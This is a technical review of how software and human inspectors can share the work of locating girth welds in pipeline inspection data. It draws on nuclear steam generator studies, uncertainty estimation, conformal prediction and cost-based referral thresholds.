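At one support plate, every team missed a crack that went an estimated 39% of the way through the wall. The cause was more likely a faint signal than a separate lapse by each team, so another analyst would probably not have helped. The teams also used a slower, rotating coil to confirm or dismiss what the first coil had found, but in dented areas its data could lead them to dismiss real flaws. A pipeline inspector who reviews the welds a model has marked could also delete some real ones, so a trial should count the correct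 labels that the review spoils as well as the errors it fixes.

### Software in place of an analyst

Software has helped analyse steam generator data since the early 1980s. It can replace the primary analyst, the secondary analyst or both. If it replaces both, guidelines from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a US non-profit research organisation, call for two independent systems. Products from different vendors may not qualify as independent if they use similar methods to detect signals. The guidelines also recommend that at least one human team review how the software characterised the signals.

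The NRC's *Application of Automated Analysis Software to Eddy Current Inspection Data* (2016) tested a widely used commercial program on recordings from the same mock-up. The program uses fixed rules, not machine learning. It finds signals above a set voltage and then checks whether their shape fits a known type of flaw. Argonne's researchers tuned it on 25 of the tubes before running it on the whole mock-up.

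They tried it with several sets of rules for each region of tube, and then with just one.

| Region | Rules | Missed flaws | False calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support plates | Several sets | 12 | 93 |
| Support plates | One set | 23 | 49 |
| Plain tube | Several sets | Slightly fewer than with one set | 175 |
| Plain tube | One set | Slightly more than with several sets | 81 |

At the support plates, the extra rules found 11 more flaws but made 44 more false calls, or four for each additional flaw. That trade is worthwhile if a missed crack could burst a tube and a false call takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. In plain tube, the rules made 94 more false calls for only a small improvement. The false-call counts are slightly too high because the researchers did not merge repeated calls on the same signal.

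With several sets of rules, the program detected more of the cracks at support plates than the human teams on average, and with one set it detected fewer. The differences were small compared with the spread between teams. In plain tube, it did better than the human average with either setting. According to the NRC study, such software can match or exceed manual analysis if the user tolerates more false calls. This was impractical at the tube-sheet, where the program made false calls on more than 30% of the sound sections.

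Many of the program's misses were weak signals, which people may also overlook. Others were plainly visible on the screen, but the program rejected them because their shape did not fit its rules. A human analyst would have had a good chance of catching these. This is the best argument for pairing software with a person, but the study compared the program with the human teams rather than testing them as a primary and secondary pair.

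The closest parallel to weld location is the program's search for landmarks. The program must find the support plates and tube ends before it can choose the right rules for each region, much as a pipeline analyst must locate the girth welds before listing the corrosion. If it cannot find all the landmarks in a tube, a person analyses that tube. Likewise, a stretch of pipeline whose welds do not match the pipe tally should go to an inspector. But according to the NRC study, the software may continue with a mislabelled landmark, apply the wrong rules and miss a flaw.

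### Referring disagreements between two models

A model's own score is one way to identify a doubtful point, and disagreement between two models is another. In *Human-machine collaborative automation strategies for ultrasonic phased array data analysis*, Tunukovic, McKnight and colleagues (2025) tried the second approach on carbon-fibre parts of the kind used in aircraft. They scanned two samples containing 36 manufactured defects, which were small pieces of plastic embedded between the layers.

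Their first model examined cross-sections through the material and flagged any that differed from sound material. Their second looked for defects in a map of the part seen from above. A third, much slower model analysed the full three-dimensional recording. The team compared three levels of automation:

| Level | Who decides | Result on 36 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Operator assistance | The inspector reviews all the data, with a model's suggestions | Cross-section model: 3 missed, 7 false calls. Map model: none missed, 4 false calls. Slow model: none missed, 9 false calls |
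| Partial automation | The system accepts what the first two models agree on, and the inspector settles the rest | 33 defects accepted, 14 areas referred |
| High automation | The slow model settles disagreements, and the inspector supervises | None missed, no false calls |

The 14 referred areas contained 3 real defects and 11 false calls. This arrangement puts the Colombian proposal into practice, and the inspector's workload looks manageable. But the map model alone would have found all 36 defects with only 4 false calls, so the cross-section model found nothing new. It helped by confirming 33 defects, which reduced the number of areas for the inspector to review from 40 to 14.

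The results at the two higher levels should be read with some caution. No inspector took part in the experiment, so the partial-automation result assumes that a person would judge all 14 areas correctly. That person would never have seen a defect that both models missed. At least one model found each of the 36 defects, but a sample of this size is compatible with a true rate of joint misses of up to about 10%. Real defects are also less uniform than plastic inserts, and Tunukovic and colleagues plan to test the system on a wider range of defects.

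The first two models together took less than three seconds per sample, and high automation took 94 seconds for one sample and 57 for the other. By comparison, an inspector needs about 40 minutes for a defect-free wing cover, a much larger part, and may need another hour or more if the cover has defects.

Two weld-location models could work in the same way if they used different signals. One might use the magnetic field and the other acceleration and vibration. Where only one model detects a weld, the inspector would decide whether there is one.

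### Showing the inspector only the flagged data

*AI-Assisted Analysis of Ultrasonic Inspections* (EPRI, 2022) describes a flagged-only arrangement for ultrasonic crack inspection of the tubes that pass through the lid of a reactor vessel. The model marks suspicious regions, and a qualified inspector decides what each one is.

EPRI tested this at a US plant in early 2022, alongside the normal inspection and independently of it. The team began with data from the plant's previous shutdown. The model flagged about 5% of the data, and the analysis took 4 hours instead of the nearly three days the analyst would have expected without it. Many flags came from a harmless condition at the ends of the tubes. The team retrained the model on site with three of the plant's files, which reduced the flagged share to 2%. They also checked that the retrained model still detected flaws in a benchmark set.

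They then used the retrained model on new data from 78 tubes. It again flagged about 2% of the data, which reduced the length to review from 7 km to 141 metres. Review took about 4 minutes per tube, or a little over five hours for all 78. The result matched the normal inspection. Only about 13% of the flags had no identifiable cause in the tube, while more than half came from weld boundaries or mechanical effects that an inspector needed to assess.

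This is encouraging evidence from real working conditions, but it is stronger evidence about workload than about missed flaws. EPRI does not state how many flaws the 78 tubes contained, and comparing two inspections cannot reveal a flaw that both missed. A separate EPRI test is more persuasive about missed flaws. It used old data from a US plant where inspectors had missed or misidentified cracks in several successive inspections. The model flagged every cracked region each time, though it marked 13% of the data to do so.

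A pipeline contractor could similarly retrain a weld finder on data from the first few kilometres of a new line, or from the previous inspection of the same line, before using it on the rest. The contractor would have to check, as EPRI did, that removing false calls had not also removed real welds.

### The arguments for more and less automation

Supporters of automation first cite the limits of human attention. EPRI points out that inspectors have to search large amounts of harmless data for the small part that matters, under time pressure and with many distractions. Fatigue or a brief loss of focus can make them miss it. If software removes most of the harmless data, inspectors can concentrate on the rest, and the plant needs fewer scarce specialists during a shutdown.

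ENIQ also argues that models are more consistent than inspectors. Even experienced inspectors vary, and may perform differently in an exam than at work, while a model should behave the same way in both settings once its developers have frozen it. This is true, but a consistent model will also repeat the same mistake at every similar weld. Consistency guarantees good results only where the new data resemble the test data.

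The main argument for having a person examine all the data is that it may contain something unexpected. Tunukovic and colleagues argue that trained inspectors should cope better with something new because they work from physical principles as well as familiar patterns. They also rate full human analysis as the easiest to trace and explain, and cite evidence that people who hand a task to automation get worse at doing it themselves. The NRC study raises a similar concern about software that can recognize only the types of damage in its database, and recommends keeping manual analysis in the process, particularly where software would replace both analysts.

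None of these sources proposes abandoning software or removing people entirely in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether a person must see the data that the software classifies as harmless. The experiments here cannot settle that question, because none measured how many of the model's misses an inspector would have caught by examining all the data.

### What should decide the choice

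Inspectors can realistically analyse all the data from a short line, but doing so for thousands of kilometres becomes expensive. For weld location, the number of doubtful points matters more than the length of the recording, because most welds are easy to recognise. A contractor can count the doubtful points on an old recording before committing to an arrangement.

A missed crack can cause a leak, so designers of flaw detectors accept many false calls to avoid missing one. In locating welds, the two kinds of error are closer in seriousness, because a missed weld and a false one can each send a crew to the wrong pipe. This favours an arrangement that can correct both kinds of error over one that shows the inspector only the model's weld calls. An error beside severe corrosion also matters much more than one in a stretch that nobody plans to excavate.

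**Independence of errors.** A second analysis is valuable only if it fails in different places from the first. If the two analyses miss shares m₁ and m₂ of the welds, and the correlation between their misses is ρ, then

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ√[m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)]

Suppose a model and an inspector each miss 60 of 3,000 welds (2%). If their misses are independent, they will both miss only about one weld. With a correlation of 0.3, they will both miss about 19, and with a correlation of 1, they will miss the same 60. Nobody has published this correlation for weld location, although a contractor could estimate it from a pipeline whose welds it has verified.

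Some correlation is almost inevitable if both analyses use the same recording, because a weld with a faint signal is difficult for both the model and the inspector. Using different sensors would reduce it, as would using the pipe tally, which does not depend on the signal. Hiding the model's answer until the inspector has finished also helps, but this is possible only if the inspector analyses the data separately.

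**Available staff.** The steam generator arrangement needs two full analyses and people to resolve the differences. A contractor with only one experienced analyst cannot copy it, but could let software do one of the analyses or have the analyst review only the doubtful points. The contractor should also have the analyst work through some ordinary stretches without help, to stay in practice.

For a familiar tool on a line with a reasonably good pipe tally, it is sensible to have the software refer doubtful points to an inspector, provided that it also refers unusual gaps and mismatches with the tally. On a new line or with a new tool, there is less reason to trust the model's confident labels, so an inspector should analyse the whole recording first and use the model as a check, at least until the contractor knows which errors the model makes there.

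## Choosing which points go to the inspector

Referring only the doubtful points to the inspector saves work if the software can identify them. Arizmendi and colleagues published only overall error rates, so a contractor following their proposal would need a probability for each point and thresholds for referring it. The contractor would also need a safeguard against badly wrong probabilities, which is harder to arrange.

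### Turning scores into probabilities

A support vector machine labels a record by the sign of its score, f(x). A record that scores 0.1 lies much closer to the boundary than one that scores 3, so an inspector with an hour to spare could start with the scores nearest zero. The Colombian team probably worked without graded scores. If their printed error rates do come from outputs of exactly 0 or 1, Weka gave every label the same certainty, although it has an option that produces graded outputs.

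A score of 3 does not correspond to any particular percentage, however. John Platt proposed the standard conversion in 1999, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

p = 1 / [1 + exp(A·f(x) + B)]

A, which is normally negative, sets the steepness of the curve, and B shifts it sideways. The developer picks the A and B that best fit the labels of some calibration points. With A = −2 and B = 0, a score of 0 becomes 50%, a score of 1 becomes 88% and a score of 2 becomes 98%. The calibration points must be ones the model did not train on, because training pushes the scores of the training points away from the boundary.

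If probabilities are calibrated, about 80% of the points given 80% are welds. The developer can check this by grouping points with similar probabilities and counting the welds in each group. The check works well in the middle of the range but poorly at the ends, where the limits for referral usually lie. For example, a group of 100 points given 1% should contain one weld, but one weld in 100 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 0.03% to 5.4%.

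The Colombian training data create a further problem, because half of the points were welds. A curve fitted to such data gives probabilities for a pipeline in which half of all points are welds. If the real base rate is b, the corrected probability is

p′ = p·b / [p·b + (1 − p)(1 − b)]

A point rated 90% likely to be a weld on balanced data is a weld only 45% of the time if one stretch in 12 contains a weld. The figure drops to 1.2% if the software judges every record separately and one record in 717 is a weld. Both corrected figures assume that welds look the same in the balanced and unbalanced data, and that the other points do too.

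Poor calibration can also waste the inspector's time. In *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026), a test of surface-defect classification, the software sent every case with a confidence below 90% to a person, which meant 237 of 270 cases. It made two errors, both among the 14 cases below 60%. In the 223 cases between 60% and 90%, the average confidence was about 80%, yet every label was correct. Better calibration would have raised those scores and spared the reviewer most of the work. None of the 33 cases that the software accepted was wrong, but a sample that small is compatible with an error rate of up to 10.6%.

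### Disagreement among models

A probability of 50% may mean that the signal is faint and half of all points with such a signal are welds. It may also mean that the training data contained nothing similar, in which case the output is close to arbitrary. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic, and more training data reduces only the second. *Deep Learning Techniques for Magnetic Flux Leakage Inspection with Uncertainty Quantification* (Li, 2019) estimated both for simulated magnetic signals from metal loss in pipes, and found that classification accuracy was related to the uncertainty.

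One way to measure epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of networks from different random starting weights and measure how much their answers vary. The networks tend to agree on inputs that resemble the training data and to disagree elsewhere, because training did not constrain their answers there.

The most detailed test for in-line inspection is in Pyle's doctoral thesis, *Application of machine learning to ultrasonic nondestructive evaluation* (2023), which the inspection company Baker Hughes partly sponsored. The networks estimated the depth of cracks that another program had already found; they did not locate welds. Pyle trained them on 14,343 sets of simulated ultrasonic images and tested them on 1,269 sets of real measurements. *Uncertainty quantification for deep learning applied to ultrasonic inline pipe inspection*, by Pyle, Wilcox and colleagues, explains that the "cracks"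 in the real measurements were notches machined by electrical discharge.

Pyle compared three methods. The plain ensemble had 60 networks. A modified ensemble of the same size added constraints that keep unusual inputs from looking like ordinary ones inside the network. Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation, ran a single network 200 times, switching off a random 30% of its neurons each time.

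| Method | Depth error on real notches (root mean square) | Correlation of uncertainty with error, simulated cracks | Correlation of uncertainty with error, real notches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 0.59 mm | 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Modified ensemble | 0.58 mm | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.67 mm | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The correlations leave out the most uncertain tenth of cases, where all the methods did worse. Both ensembles were good at ranking the real notches by likely error, which is enough to decide what to review first, but they clearly underestimated the size of the error on real data. Pyle concludes that using the uncertainty as an error estimate requires rescaling it with real measurements.

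The 5 mm long notches caused the most trouble. The simulation modeled that length poorly, so all the networks underestimated the notches' depth. The modified ensemble gave these notches a higher average uncertainty than 92% of the other real cases, but it was still far too low for the size of the errors. An ensemble's uncertainty measures disagreement among its networks, and networks that learned from the same faulty data can agree on a wrong answer. Sixty weld finders trained on the one Colombian recording would likewise all learn its peculiarities.

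Pyle also tested 76 unfamiliar sets, which covered drilled holes, cracks buried inside the wall and metal with no defect. For 60% of these, the modified ensemble's uncertainty was higher than for 90% of the real notches, excluding the 5 mm ones. A threshold that sent the most uncertain tenth of ordinary cases to an inspector would therefore also have sent about 60% of the unfamiliar ones. Monte Carlo dropout barely separated the unfamiliar cases from the ordinary ones.

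Pyle suggests setting the cut-off from simulated data when real validation data are lacking. This worked for the modified ensemble, where almost all measurements with depth errors above 1 mm fell beyond the 90th percentile of the simulated cases. With the plain ensemble, the same cut-off would have sent nearly every real measurement to the inspector. The 60 networks took about six hours to train and 8 milliseconds to process a set of images, so computing time was not an obstacle.

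### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction works with any model. It gives each point a set of possible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. For weld location, the contractor would set aside calibration points with known labels and choose a tolerable error rate α, say 1%. For every real weld among these points, the software calculates how badly the label "weld" fits, for example as 100% minus the probability the model gave that label. It sorts the n results from best fit to worst and uses the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit. With 300 welds, that is position 298.

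The software finds a limit for "no weld" in the same way from the other calibration points. It then tests both labels on each new point and keeps each label that fits no worse than its limit. Suppose it keeps "weld" when the probability of a weld is above 4%, and "no weld" when that probability is below 85%. It then accepts a point at 95% as a weld and a point at 2% as plain pipe. It keeps both labels for a point at 50%, so that point goes to the inspector. With a very accurate model, there may be a gap between the two ranges. A point in that gap gets neither label and should also go to the inspector.

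The guarantee is that, on average, at least 99% of real welds will keep the label "weld". It holds even if the model is poor or its probabilities are badly calibrated, though a poor model will refer many more points. The guarantee does not mean that 99% of the accepted labels are correct, because that also depends on the base rate.

Setting a separate limit for each label is important because a guarantee averaged over all the data can hide failure on rare classes, as Combes, Coeurjolly and Dervillé (2026) point out in *Macro Mondrian Conformal Risk Control*. Welds make up only 0.14% of the Colombian records, so a program with one common limit could drop the correct label from every weld and still meet a 99% guarantee. With the data divided into one-metre stretches, it could drop the correct label from 360 of the 3,000 welds and still meet the guarantee.

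Separate limits need enough examples of each class. A 99% guarantee for welds takes at least 99 calibration welds, and a 99.9% guarantee takes 999. With fewer, the software has to keep the label "weld" on every point. Combes and colleagues avoid this problem by controlling a weighted average across groups, in which rare groups count for more. That could help with small subgroups, such as welds at bends, though the average can be good even when the results for one subgroup are bad. For the choice between weld and no weld, most pipelines have enough welds for separate limits.

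*Uncertainty-aware Feedback Loop Diagnosis* (2026) describes a semiconductor inspection system with a separate limit for each class of defect. The system scans a silicon wafer in steps and accepts a defect label only when it passes the limit for its class. The strict limits leave more labels undecided. If a wafer is still undecided after the last scan, another neural network chooses the label. A pipeline contractor who did the same would lose the benefit of referral, because the most doubtful points would never reach an inspector.

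### Neighbouring records and new pipelines

The conformal guarantee requires the calibration points and the new points to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would not change their statistics. Platt's curve relies on a similar assumption, and pipeline data can easily violate both.

Neighbouring records largely repeat one another. The Colombian tool made about 60 records per metre, so 6,000 consecutive records cover only 100 metres of pipe and about eight welds. Limits based on those records would look precise but depend on only about eight welds.

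Suleiman, Serpoosh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Near-Perfect Accuracy Claims in Machine-Learning-Based Leak Detection for Two-Phase Pipelines*, measured how misleading a leak-detection model's accuracy can be when its training and test data come from the same flow conditions. They used pressure recordings from a six-metre test loop run at 15 combinations of air and water speeds, and divided each 30-second recording into 52 overlapping windows. An earlier paper from the same research programme had reported 100% accuracy. In the 2026 study, the model classified 93.3% of windows correctly when training and test windows came from the same flow conditions. On a condition it had not trained on, accuracy fell to 59.1%, and 34.1% of the windows without a leak triggered alarms. Guessing among the three leak states would have been right 33.3% of the time.

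About nine-tenths of the drop in accuracy came from changing how the team divided the data, and the rest came from removing flow speeds from the model's inputs. All nine types of classifier the team tried did badly on unfamiliar conditions. A weld finder should lose less accuracy than this on a new line, but its developer still needs to calibrate it on pipelines not used in training. Ten old pipelines with 3,000 welds each therefore count as closer to ten examples than to 30,000.

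On a new line, an inspector could label a few hundred points before the software accepts anything, and the contractor could use these labels to refit the curve and the conformal limits. The points should come from all along the line, because the first few kilometres may have thicker pipe or slower flow than the rest. A new type of tool changes the signal, so the contractor should discard the old calibration.

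### Confident errors on unfamiliar signals

Calibration corrects probabilities on average, so it cannot identify individual points where the model is confident but wrong. The Colombian support vector machine could make such errors because its kernel, K, which measures similarity, falls towards zero for a record unlike anything in the training data. The score is then close to the constant b. If b is strongly negative, the software will label the unfamiliar signal "no weld" with high confidence.

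Neural networks can also be overconfident. *Human in the Loop Visual Inspection for Safety Critical Systems* (Wiggerthale and Reich, 2025) used Monte Carlo dropout to measure the uncertainty of two networks on photographs of hot-rolled steel. About a quarter of one network's wrong answers had an uncertainty close to zero, so no sensible limit on uncertainty would have caught them.

The software therefore needs to check for unfamiliar signals before it uses the probability. The easiest check is whether a reading falls within a set range. Arizmendi and colleagues deleted readings outside limits set by their experts, which is reasonable when preparing training data. In service, the software should send any stretch of pipe with such readings to the inspector, since they may come from something unusual in the pipe.

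A more sensitive screen measures the distance from each new record to the nearest training records, and refers any record that is farther away than 99% of known, ordinary points. By design, it also refers 1% of ordinary points, which adds about 360 reviews for 36,000 one-metre stretches.

The contractor could instead train a separate detector only on ordinary pipe and ordinary welds, and refer to the inspector anything that deviates from both. *Trustworthy Visual Quality Inspection under Data Scarcity in Manufacturing* (2026) puts such a detector in front of its classifier to inspect the printing on electric shavers. The detector trains on defect-free samples, so it needs no examples of the unusual cases, which are scarce.

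Recording conditions can also help decide which points go to the inspector. Wiggerthale and Reich noticed that most of their doubtful images had poor lighting, so they set brightness limits beyond which a person must check the label. Software for a pipeline tool might use speed in the same way, referring stretches where the tool travelled much faster or slower than it did in the calibration data.

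Some unfamiliar objects will pass every screen because they look ordinary. Among Pyle's unfamiliar defects, a small drilled hole near the back wall had the lowest uncertainty, and its images looked much like those of a real crack. A repair sleeve might resemble a weld on every sensor, in which case only the pipe tally or the spacing would reveal the difference.

If a screen designed to refer 1% of ordinary points refers 20% of the points in a new recording, the line or the tool probably differs from those in the calibration data, and an inspector should analyse the whole recording.

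### Setting the limits from costs

For points that pass the screens, the choice of limits is a question of cost. Let p be the calibrated probability that a point is a weld, r the cost of a review, f the cost of a false call and m the cost of a missed weld. Assume for now that the inspector is always right. Accepting "weld" costs (1 − p)f on average, accepting "no weld" costs pm, and referring the point costs r. The software should therefore

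- accept "weld" if p is above 1 − r/f,
- accept "no weld" if p is below r/m, and
- refer the point if p is in between.

With invented costs of 50 for a review, 500 for a false call and 5,000 for a missed weld, the upper limit is 1 − 50/500 = 90% and the lower limit is 50/5,000 = 1%.

| Probability of a weld | Average cost of accepting "weld" | Average cost of accepting "no weld" | Cost of referring | Cheapest choice |
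|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 497.50 | 25 | 50 | Accept "no weld" |
| 9% | 455 | 450 | 50 | Refer |
| 50% | 250 | 2,500 | 50 | Refer |
| 95% | 25 | 4,750 | 50 | Accept "weld" |

The referral band is lopsided because a missed weld costs ten times as much as a false call in this example. If both errors cost 500, the band runs from 10% to 90%. If both cost 5,000, as they might beside severe corrosion, it runs from 1% to 99%. An operator can set different costs for different parts of the line. If a review cost more than about 455 in the original example, referral would never reduce the expected cost, and the software should accept "weld" at any probability above 9.1%.

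The effort a review takes depends on what counts as one point. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026) discusses this problem for software that labels images pixel by pixel, where referring single pixels can produce a patchwork that is impractical to review. A weld finder should merge neighbouring hits first, then refer each merged candidate once, with the surrounding trace.

The same paper traces withholding doubtful answers to a 1970 article by C. K. Chow. Chow's reject rule treats all errors as equally serious and withholds an answer when the probability of the best label falls below a fixed limit. For neural networks, Geifman and El-Yaniv later formalised the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share of answers accepted. A contractor and operator who cannot agree on costs could choose a tolerable error rate and read from the curve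 how much review it requires.

If referral depends only on the predicted label, cracks that the model misses can go unreviewed. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues, 2025) modelled the costs for weld radiographs, accounting for whether welds were sound but not for their location. In its hybrid arrangement, an inspector reviewed a radiograph, at a cost of £350, only if the machine-learning model predicted cracking or lack of penetration (a weld that does not go deep enough). For sound welds, this cost about £44 per radiograph, compared with £350 for full manual review. For cracked welds, it cost £3,441, compared with £1,350, because nobody reviewed the cracks that the model had labelled "no anomaly". The hybrid was the cheapest option overall only if at least 84.5% of the welds were sound, assuming an even mix of defects.

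A referral band would fill this gap. In their figures, an unrepaired crack costs about £47,750 more on average than a repaired one, so a review is worthwhile whenever the chance of a crack exceeds 350/47,750, or about 0.7%. The band would send the inspector a radiograph that the model called sound but that had a 2% chance of a crack, which the hybrid never does.

### Inspectors' errors and limited time

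Inspectors also make mistakes, which makes referral less valuable. If an inspector gives the wrong answer at a rate e, whether or not the point is a weld, then a referral costs r + e[pm + (1 − p)f]. The software should now accept "weld" above

[(1 − e)f − r] / [(1 − e)f + em]

and accept "no weld" below

(r + ef) / [(1 − e)m + ef]

With the same invented costs, the band shrinks quickly:

| Inspector's error rate | Refer between |
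|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% and 90% |
| 2% | 1.2% and 75% |
| 5% | 1.6% and 59% |
| 10% | 2.2% and 42% |

The upper limit falls much further than the lower one rises. For a point with an 80% chance of being a weld, accepting "weld" costs 100 on average. Referring it to an inspector with a 5% error rate costs 255 on average, with 50 for the review and 205 for possible mistakes, mainly because rejecting a real weld is expensive. The relevant error rate is the inspector's rate on referred points, which is probably higher than their average.

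If the inspector does not have time to review every point in the band, the software should rank them by how much money a review would save. With a perfect inspector, the saving is the smaller of (1 − p)f and pm, minus r. In the example, it is greatest at about 9%, where accepting either label would cost about 455. Accepting "weld" at 50% would cost only 250, so software that referred the points nearest 50% would use the inspector's time badly.

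The limit works like a higher price for each review. If the band from 1% to 90% contains too many points, raising r from 50 to 100 narrows it to 2%–80%, and raising r to 200 narrows it to 4%–60%. The contractor can keep raising r until the remaining points fit the time available. The contractor should give the points that drop out the cheaper label and record in the pipe tally that nobody reviewed them.

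These formulas use one error rate for the inspector, although some inspectors may be excellent on faint welds and poor near valves. Research on "learning to defer", including papers by Madras, Pitassi and Zemel in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020, accounts for such differences. The developer trains the system on points that have both a true label and a person's answer, and the system learns to hand over the points where the person is more likely than the system to be right. This suits weld location in principle, but it requires inspectors' answers on many points, including easy ones, and independent proof of where the welds are. Few contractors are likely to have these data, and until they do, fixed limits are easier to justify and to explain to an operator.

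### Tests of referral in other industries

Developers can also train a model to abstain without data about the person who will take over. Butt, Romanelli and de Guzman (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty-Aware Defect Detection for Quality Control in Medical Device Manufacturing*, added an extra output to a classifier for abstaining. A setting, k, controls how strongly training rewards an answer compared with abstaining. They proved that k should lie between 1 and the number of classes, so between 1 and 2 when the classes are weld and no weld. Below that range the model does best by always abstaining, and above it by never abstaining.

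In a test on 266,170 medical device reports, having the model abstain on 10% reduced the error rate among the rest by 48%. The abstentions therefore contained about 53% of all the errors, compared with the 10% or so expected in a random tenth of the reports. This is useful, but nearly half of the errors were still in the answers that were accepted. When the model abstained on about 30%, its remaining answers were almost perfect. The test used written reports rather than inspected parts, and nobody reviewed the abstentions, so it is weak evidence of how an inspection would have ended.

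Wiggerthale and Reich ran a test closer to an inspection, using 1,800 photographs of six kinds of steel surface defect. Their system referred an image to a person if either of two networks was too uncertain or if the networks disagreed. It referred 22 of the 144 images left out of training, or 15%. Disagreement accounted for only 6 of those 22, so a system that relied on it alone would have referred far fewer.

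After retraining one network and adding the brightness limits, the team reported an accuracy of 98.65%, and the system flagged every wrong answer. However, there were only one or two errors to flag if the test images were among the 144 left out of training. The team also used test images to choose the brightness limits, and has not tried the system on a production line.

A referral can also include the labels that seem most plausible. The system in *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026) returns one defect type when its confidence is high enough and two when the uncertainty is mainly between a plausible pair. It sends the remaining wafers to a person. A weld finder with more than two labels could similarly report "weld or sleeve", so the inspector would know what to look for in the signal and the repair records.

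### Reviewing a sample of the accepted labels

However the contractor sets the band, the inspector should also review a random sample of points outside it. Otherwise nobody sees the errors the model makes with high confidence. The contractor would also have new labels only for doubtful points, and could not use them to check whether predictions made with 99% confidence are still correct 99% of the time. Wiggerthale and Reich recommend checking random predictions regularly, for example once per shift, and more often where mistakes are dangerous.

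The sample should include both accepted "weld" labels and accepted "no weld" labels. If an inspector checks 300 random "weld" labels and finds no mistakes, the contractor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% are wrong, which is about 29 of the 2,900 accepted welds. The same result for "no weld" labels is much less reassuring, because 1% of 32,000 stretches is 320 missed welds.

Sampling some groups more heavily makes better use of the inspector's time. For example, the inspector could review one in five of the stretches with probabilities just below the lower limit, between 0.1% and 1%, and one in 100 of those below 0.1%. To estimate the total number of missed welds, the contractor counts each one found in the first group as five and each one found in the second as 100. The software should mix the sampled stretches in with the referred ones and leave them unmarked, so that the inspector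 examines them just as carefully.

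## Deciding a referred point from signals, records and experience

Software may refer a point because its score is uncertain, its signal is unfamiliar or the distance to the next weld looks wrong. Arizmendi and colleagues left such points to the inspector without giving a procedure. A sensible order of work is:

1. Read the raw signals before looking at the model's label.
2. Align the recording with the pipe tally and correct for odometer drift.
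3. Check the distances to the neighbouring welds.
4. Compare earlier inspections of the same pipe.
5. Look for a repair, fitting or illegal tap that could explain the signal.
6. Accept the weld, reject it, leave the point open or excavate.

In an invented example, the software has referred a point at 18,398.0 metres on the odometer. It labelled the point "no weld", with a 30% chance of a weld. The nearest clear welds are at 18,386.0 and 18,410.2 metres, and the software found nothing else between them.

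### Reading the signals

The inspector opens the trace with a few pipe lengths on either side and keeps the label hidden. The clear welds nearby are the best comparison, because the same tool recorded them at about the same speed in similar pipe. A girth weld should disturb the sensors all the way round the pipe and make the tool slow down and then speed up. A low bead may barely slow the tool, so a missing speed change is weaker evidence against a weld than a missing magnetic signal.

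The inspector should write down this first reading, with a rough level of confidence, before going further. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether the inspector saw a weld in the trace or inferred one from the pipe tally.

A closer look at the raw data can be worth the time. NDT Global, an inspection company, reports that detailed analysis of the ultrasonic signals from a 6-inch pipeline gave accurate results for features that standard analysis could not handle. Field measurements confirmed the results. Some of these features were at girth welds, but the project did not test whether analysts can locate the welds.

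### Finding the point in the pipe tally

The odometer reading alone is not enough to find the point in the tally. Readings from two runs along the same route can differ by up to 1% of the distance travelled, according to Cenosco's *ILI Comparison Girth Weld Matching Data*. After 10 km, that is up to 100 metres, or about eight pipe lengths.

Analysts therefore match the two sets of welds in sequence. *ILI Metal Loss Growth Analysis* (Mark Madden and Russ Council, Pipeline & Gas Journal, 2016) describes this matching and draws on inspections of 45 pipelines by five tool vendors. Analysts correct the length error one pipe at a time, because stretching the whole recording by a single factor would spread the error from a local wheel slip over kilometres of unaffected pipe.

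If the clear welds on either side of the point are at R₁ and R₂ in the recording, and at T₁ and T₂ in the tally, then a point at x in the recording has the tally position

T₁ + (x − R₁)(T₂ − T₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

Suppose the tally lists the two clear welds at 18,236.0 and 18,260.0 metres. The odometer is then about 150 metres ahead, so the doubtful point's corrected position is 18,247.9 metres, and the tally lists a weld at 18,248.0. Without the correction, the inspector would have looked up 18,398.0 metres. If all the pipes there are 12 metres long, that is exactly halfway between two welds, and the tally would have seemed to rule out a weld at the doubtful point.

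This depends on matching the right pair of clear welds. In a long stretch of 12-metre pipes, the inspector can shift the whole match by one pipe by mistake, and every length will still agree. Cenosco notes that two runs may start one or two welds apart, so this mistake is easy to make. To avoid it, the inspector should work outwards from something distinctive, such as an unusually short pipe or a valve. Pipeline & Gas Journal (2019) describes a similar alignment with the operator's records, which starts from known points such as valves and allows a set tolerance.

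*Enhanced Use of ILI Data to Improve Integrity Decisions*, a 2012 conference paper, proposes matching on a combination of pipe length, wall thickness, the number of girth welds and the position of the lengthwise seam. The seam can also help to decide the doubtful point, because neighbouring pipes usually have their seams at different positions around the circumference. If the seam changes position at that point, there is almost certainly a girth weld there; if it runs straight through, a weld is unlikely. The inspector must first allow for the tool's rotation, and the check doesn't work on seamless pipe.

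### Checking the spacing

In the example, leaving out the doubtful point gives a 24.2-metre pipe, the double length typical of a missed weld. Adding a weld at that point gives pipes of 12.0 and 12.2 metres, as expected. If the builder used only 12-metre pipe, there must be a weld somewhere in that 24.2-metre length.

The signal's position matters as well as the length of the gap. If the signal had been at 18,391.5 metres, a weld there would have given pipes of 5.5 and 18.7 metres. The second is too long to be a single pipe, so a weld would still be missing, and the inspector should question whether the signal came from a weld.

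Cenosco's handbook includes an example of the opposite problem. The older run has a weld every 12 metres. The newer one has an additional weld at 40.00 metres, between those at 36.68 and 48.62, splitting an 11.94-metre pipe into pieces of 3.32 and 8.62 metres. The program skips pipes whose lengths differ by more than 5% between runs and resumes matching when the lengths agree again, so it leaves the weld at 40 metres unmatched. This is fine for comparing corrosion, but the unmatched weld may still be real. A crew may have replaced 3.32 metres of pipe beside an existing weld, or the first inspection may have missed a weld that was already there.

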